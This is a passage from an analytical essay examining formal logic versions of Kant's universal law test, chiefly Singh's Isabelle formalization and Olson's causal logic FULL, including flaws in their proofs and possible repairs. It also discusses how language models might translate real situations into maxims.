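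The joking lemma's assumptions may contradict each other even without the FUL. A joke is a maxim whose goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. The natural way to write "the goal requires belief" is as a material implication from the goal to the belief. But under the printed definition, a well-formed maxim's goal is false at every world, and a false sentence materially implies everything. Every well-formed maxim's goal would then require belief, so none could be a joke. This would explain why the published proof cites only the structure of the maxim, its well-formedness and the assumption that it is a joke. By the same reasoning, the lying lemma's assumption that everyone's version of the maxim is well-formed would make any maxim count as a lie.

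The proof about the murderer is stranger, because it cites only that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that he is at the door at every world. Neither fact involves your maxim, which is the one being tested. The paper does not print the murderer's maxim, but if coming to the door is his act or his goal, well-formedness means that he is never at the door, which contradicts the other fact. In any case, the lemma also assumes that your maxim is well-formed, so under the printed definitions the FUL prohibits it.

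Singh noticed that the proof leaves most of the assumptions unused. According to a comment in the code, they are too weak to generate a prohibition on lying to a liar. But failing to prove that an act is prohibited does not prove that it is permissible. The FUL implies only that a maxim is prohibited if it fails the test, so it cannot be used to show that a maxim is permissible, and neither permissibility proof cites it. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) uses a rule that makes a maxim permissible if and only if it passes the test.

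Nitpick could test whether the lemmas are vacuous. Singh used it to look for a model of the axioms, but the paper does not report a similar check of each lemma's assumptions together with the FUL. A model would show that the lemma is not vacuous. If Nitpick found none, the result would be inconclusive because it searches only small models, but someone could then use Isabelle to try to prove a contradiction from the assumptions.

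### A possible repair

The natural repair is to weaken the well-formedness condition so that it requires only some world where the circumstances hold without the goal, and some world, possibly a different one, where they hold without the act. Ann's maxim would then be well-formed as long as she could be short of cash without making a false promise, and could be short of cash without getting the money. The weaker condition matches Singh's verbal explanation and still excludes the breakfast maxim.

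This repair would not be enough if willing a maxim means doing the act at every world where the circumstances hold. A person would then fail to will the maxim exactly when the circumstances hold without the act at some world, so the test would again prohibit everything. The code would have to evaluate both willing and effectiveness one world at a time, so that a maxim fails if its goal does not come about at any world where everyone acts on it.

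With both changes, the argument against lying works on paper. In any world where the circumstances hold and everyone acts on the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood, so by the convention of trust nobody believes it. The liar's goal requires someone to believe it, so the goal fails. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, and this time the argument uses the assumptions about lying and trust.

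An if-and-only-if rule could show that joking is permissible, but only with the premise that a story can still amuse people when everyone tells it and nobody believes it. Singh's assumptions do not include this premise. Someone would also have to prove the murderer case again, using the assumptions about belief that the published proof leaves out.

The repaired axiom would also forbid far too much if "prohibited" means only that the person ought not to do the act in the circumstances. Suppose someone eats lunch at noon to be the only person who does. If everyone did this, the goal would fail, so the axiom would prohibit eating lunch at noon. It would also prohibit skipping lunch at noon, because someone might skip it to be the only one who does. These verdicts would apply to everyone, including people who eat lunch because they are hungry. A lie and a joke can also share their act and circumstances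 and differ only in their goals, so the verdict has to depend on the goal as well.

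## How much of Kant the formalization captures

### Singh's eight tests

Singh measured faithfulness to Kant with eight tests, each for a property that Kant's rule ought to have, and used Isabelle to run them on three systems. Dyadic deontic logic (DDL) with no Kantian axiom served as a control and passed none. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two, and Singh's own system passed all eight.

Kroy's version passes the two most basic tests. It does not already follow from DDL, which contains nothing specific to Kant, and it makes a duty for one person a duty for everyone. As Singh implements it, Kroy's rule is that an act permissible for someone is permissible for everyone. This stops people from making exceptions of themselves, but it can't prohibit any act on its own, because it still holds if everyone is permitted to make false promises. Olson regards Kroy's rule as a version of the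 Golden Rule, which is more trivial than Kant's test.

The other tests require that duties never conflict, that they can be combined, and that the system represents maxims. The system must also prohibit acts that not everyone could do, and it must be able to prohibit both acts that rely on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The test about acts that not everyone could do is debatable, because winning a race is such an act and there is nothing wrong with it.

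Singh chose the tests and checked the system against them during development, so the perfect score mainly shows that the system does what Singh designed it to do. None of the tests requires the system to permit a harmless act. The axiom as printed prohibits every well-formed maxim, so it could pass the tests on promising and killing even though it would also prohibit giving directions to a stranger.

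Two of Singh's results, the distributive property and the absence of conflicting duties, do not seem to follow from the printed definitions. The distributive property is that a duty to do A together with a duty to do B is equivalent to a duty to do both. This rules out conflicts, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But Carmo and Jones's weakened condition 5(c) allows conflicts, and the printed FUL axiom does not exclude them. Suppose that a proposition is obligatory in a context whenever it is true at some world there. All five conditions on obligation then hold, and so does the FUL, on the natural definition of "prohibited". Yet if James could marry Alice or not marry her, he has a duty to marry her and a duty not to. Either Singh's source code differs from the printed definitions on this point, or the two results are mistaken.

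Adding the distributive property as an axiom could do more harm than good. If it holds in every context, it includes the original, stronger 5(c). Under Kjos-Hanssen's classification, a model with finitely many worlds then has at most one forbidden world, so a duty not to lie could hold in a context only if at most one world there contained a lie. The problem doesn't arise if the property covers only unconditional duties, as Singh writes it. In the earlier dog example, unconditional duties combine freely, even though both worlds with a dog violate one of them.

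### Olson's causal version

Olson's logic, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), also follows Korsgaard's practical reading but treats effectiveness as a causal matter. Singh's definition requires only that willing the maxim and reaching the goal go together, which could be a coincidence. Olson adds an operator for causation and four main principles about rational agents:

- Someone who acts on a maxim does the act, wills the purpose, and is right that the act causes the purpose.
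- Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite.
- Whoever wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- Whoever wills anything is alive.

Olson universalizes a maxim by replacing the names in it with variables, so that everyone who has the purpose does the act. Each person then acts for their own purpose, whereas in Singh's system everyone promises falsely when Ann is short of cash. The maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from supposing that the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law.

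Olson's first example is Karli, who considers making a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. The proof needs three background facts:

1. Someone else also wants money for travel.
2. A promise to repay gets a person this money only if the other party believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Karli wills a world where everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise. By the first fact, at least one other person makes such a promise. By the third, nobody believes promises, and by the second, no promise can get anyone travel money. Karli therefore wills that her promise to Jan will not work. But in willing her maxim, she also wills that the promise will work, so the maxim is impermissible. Unlike Singh's published proof about lying, this argument uses the facts about trust.

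But the third fact is far too strong, because it means that a single false promise destroys all trust. If we add the true premise that somebody has made a false promise, Olson's rules also prohibit Karli from making an honest promise to repay, since nobody would believe that promise either. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional violations, and hopes to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

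### Two kinds of contradiction

Olson's second example is Korsgaard's job-seeker, who kills a rival. Karli murders Jan in order to be hired instead and to hold the job securely. The supplied facts include that murder achieves this only if nobody murders Karli, and that somebody wants the job in her place. In the universalized world that person kills her, so murdering Jan does not get her a secure job.

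Olson justifies the premise that there is another rival by noting that Karli can never be certain there isn't one. But this supports only the possibility of a rival, and the proof assumes that one exists. Olson also writes security into the purpose, so the proof assumes rather than shows that a killer must want it. The proof would not cover Korsgaard's revenge killer, who has a different purpose.

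The third maxim is never to help anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. Olson assumes that no one can stay alive without help from someone else. Karli therefore wills a world in which she is dead, but she must be alive to will anything.

In the false promising and murder examples, Karli wills both that her act causes her purpose and that it does not, which Olson counts as a contradiction in conception. In the example of never helping, she wills both a condition that all willing requires and its opposite, which Olson counts as a contradiction in the will. Unlike FULL, Singh's system cannot separate perfect duties from imperfect ones, because it only tests whether a maxim defeats its own goal.

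Olson's formal result is not quite Kant's duty to help others. In FULL, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. The logic therefore yields a duty for Karli to help someone in order to have time for leisure. Olson reads this as a duty to help someone, but the purpose is still in the formula, and helping someone would not normally give Karli more free time. FULL also does not represent time, so the formula treats past and present help alike. Olson supports the premise about help by pointing to infancy and illness, but an adult who received care as a child could survive at least for a while if everyone stopped helping now.

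### Showing that an act is permissible

Olson's if-and-only-if rule can show that a maxim is permissible, which Singh's axiom cannot, but it is hard to compute. A program can prohibit a maxim by finding a contradiction, but to permit one it has to show that no contradiction exists. FULL includes first-order logic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a first-order sentence is provable. A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but otherwise it may never stop.

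For some maxims, a programmer could show consistency by building a model, but Olson leaves most of the necessary semantics to future work. Olson treats a maxim as impermissible by default unless one can prove it permissible. If a program applied this default whenever it ran out of time, it would prohibit harmless acts. It could also impose false duties, because an act becomes obligatory when omitting it is impermissible.

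Another problem is that Olson uses material implication to state the principle that people will whatever follows from what they will, and a false sentence materially implies everything. Olson says, without a formal proof, that a surgeon's maxim of cutting into a willing patient to save the patient's life is permissible. But suppose the background facts include that the surgeon has not yet made the cut. Acting on the maxim entails making the cut, so the sentence that she acts on the maxim is false and implies its own negation. By willing the maxim, she therefore also wills that she not act on it, and the test prohibits the operation.

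This consequence follows from Olson's printed rules and applies to any maxim the agent is not yet acting on, according to the background facts. Standard modal logics avoid it by restricting the principle to implications that the logic itself proves. Olson can't simply adopt this restriction, because the proofs also apply the principle to supplied facts, such as those about trust. A repaired version would have to specify which facts carry over into the imagined world.

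### Choosing the maxim

Singh and Olson both assume that someone has already formulated the agent's maxim, and both acknowledge this limitation. Philosophers' best-known worry about formulating maxims is the tailoring objection, which says that people can add details to a maxim until it passes the test. Singh's example is the maxim of lying to get easy money when one's name is John Doe. If everyone acts on it, only people named John Doe lie, so lenders still trust borrowers and the lie works. One reply is that a person's name is not morally relevant, but Singh notes that this reply requires a definition of moral relevance.

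The way a maxim is described can also make an innocent one appear to fail. Critics of Kant suggest that his test would forbid a man to marry a man in order to spend his life with him, because if all men did so, sexual reproduction would stop. Singh reports the usual Kantian reply that the relevant circumstance is that he loves a man, not that he is a man. To see this, a person has to know that people usually marry for love. On the practical reading, though, even the original maxim seems to pass, because the end of reproduction wouldn't prevent the man from achieving his goal of spending his life with his husband.

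Singh's other example is a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Singh wants the maxim to mention the hospital as well as the war and the goal of ending it soon. But mentioning the hospital might not change the verdict. On the practical reading, the test is whether such bombing would still end wars if everyone did it, so the civilians matter only if harming them affects the answer. Kant's formula about treating people as ends, which Bentzen and Lindner formalized, seems more relevant to the civilians.

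Olson tries to prevent people from tailoring maxims to pass the test by leaving out circumstances. Replacing names with variables also helps, because people then can't make a rule just for themselves by using their own names. But they can still tailor the description of the act. Olson's example is describing a murder as destroying a collection of cells, which is true and might pass the test. Leaving out circumstances is also a problem because some of them matter. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, considers a promise to give someone $5,000 made under duress. Without circumstances in the maxim, a programmer would have to define breaking such a promise as a separate type of act.

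Sanwoolu also discusses an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argues that new facts can reverse a moral judgement more than once. Causing someone pain is wrong, but may not be if the pain is a legal punishment, and is wrong again if the court convicted that person unjustly. Kant's test applies only after someone has decided which of these facts belong in the maxim. Sanwoolu replies that people revise their maxims through practical judgement, the ability to recognize which features of a situation matter. This is a plausible account of how people revise maxims, but neither Singh nor Olson has formalized that ability.

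### The facts behind a verdict

Even with a good maxim, the verdict depends on how people would respond. Singh and Olson both assume a complete loss of trust, but if everyone short of cash made false promises, real lenders might refuse all loans, ask for security or charge more interest. The false promise might still work, depending on how many people were short of cash and how easily lenders could identify them.

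Under Olson's rule, an agent that knows nothing about trust will find no contradiction in a false promise, so the promise is permissible. Adding facts can create contradictions but never remove them. A machine with little information about the world would therefore tend to be too permissive, unless its designers programmed it not to act on maxims it had too little information about.

Cornelius Diekmann's *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* (2023) also uses Isabelle but takes a different approach, representing an action as a pair of worlds, one before it and one after. A "maxim" is a standard that a person uses to judge such a change as good or bad, not a principle on which the person acts. Diekmann derives, for example, that stealing is bad and that property may change hands only by consent.

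Diekmann acknowledges that judging outcomes contradicts Kant, but intentions without their consequences seemed too abstract to model. A thief who finds nobody to rob leaves the world unchanged, so the formalization can't distinguish the attempt from doing nothing. Diekmann represents intentions separately, as functions that can fail, but applies maxims only to the resulting change. The formalization uses definitions and adds no new axioms, which avoids the risk that a new moral axiom will contradict the others.

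### From a real situation to a formula

Singh proposes using the system in an AI as part of an "ethics engine". An input parser would turn a real situation into a maxim, the Kantian system would evaluate the maxim, and an output parser would turn the result into an instruction. Singh built only the Kantian system, and suggests that machine learning might help choose maxims.

Language models can now do some of the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that over 90% of the formulas models write in one temporal logic are grammatically valid, but that models are much less reliable at preserving the meaning of the original text. They do better when the text is already explicit. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), where the arguments had already been broken down into premises and a conclusion, a human expert found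 that 207 of 209 translations into first-order logic were correct. Translating "Ann promises falsely to get cash" is a similar task, but it doesn't include deciding that this sentence is Ann's maxim.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google DeepMind researchers De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) combined a language model with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. The model extracted 185 moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature and wrote each as a situation with two duties. In 156 of them, the solver confirmed that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The solver cannot detect errors in the model's translation of the story. If the model overlooks a compromise that was available in the story, the solver will confirm a conflict that didn't exist.

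They then trained a smaller model to argue well about these dilemmas, from Kantian and other perspectives. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous moral choices in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. A parser could likewise produce the same maxim every time and still be wrong.

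Sanwoolu illustrates the difficulty of choosing a maxim with a case given to Gemini, Google's language model. Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and Sanwoolu asked for his maxim. Gemini's first answer was that Harry would use the oven even though it wasted energy, a maxim it classed as failing Kant's test. When Sanwoolu asked for other possibilities, Gemini gave three. Using whatever appliances were available probably failed, using this oven because he couldn't afford a better one might pass or fail, and using it just once while working towards a better solution probably passed.

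Sanwoolu takes these answers as evidence that language models have a functional equivalent of practical judgement. The answers do show that the model can think of relevant circumstances. But Harry's story gives no reason to prefer one of the four maxims over the others, and the verdict depends on which one we choose. Sanwoolu also notes that Gemini judged the maxims partly by their consequences, such as wasted resources, and not by whether Harry's will contradicted itself.

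A more basic objection is that Kant's rules do not apply to machines. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argued in 2017 that only moral agents can have such duties, and that AI systems lack the necessary autonomy, responsibility and moral motivation. Sanwoolu agrees that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that they can still follow Kantian rules. A child may tell the truth because a parent forbids lying, without understanding why lying is wrong. Designers could constrain an AI in the same way without holding it morally responsible.

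This answers the objection if the aim is only good conduct, but it leaves open what an AI's maxim would be. Kant's test applies to the principle on which an agent acts, and an AI without a will may have no such principle. Designers could require a system to state a maxim before acting, but they would need evidence that the maxim guided its actions.

Leading developers now describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, both combine firm limits with broader principles that the models must use judgement to apply.
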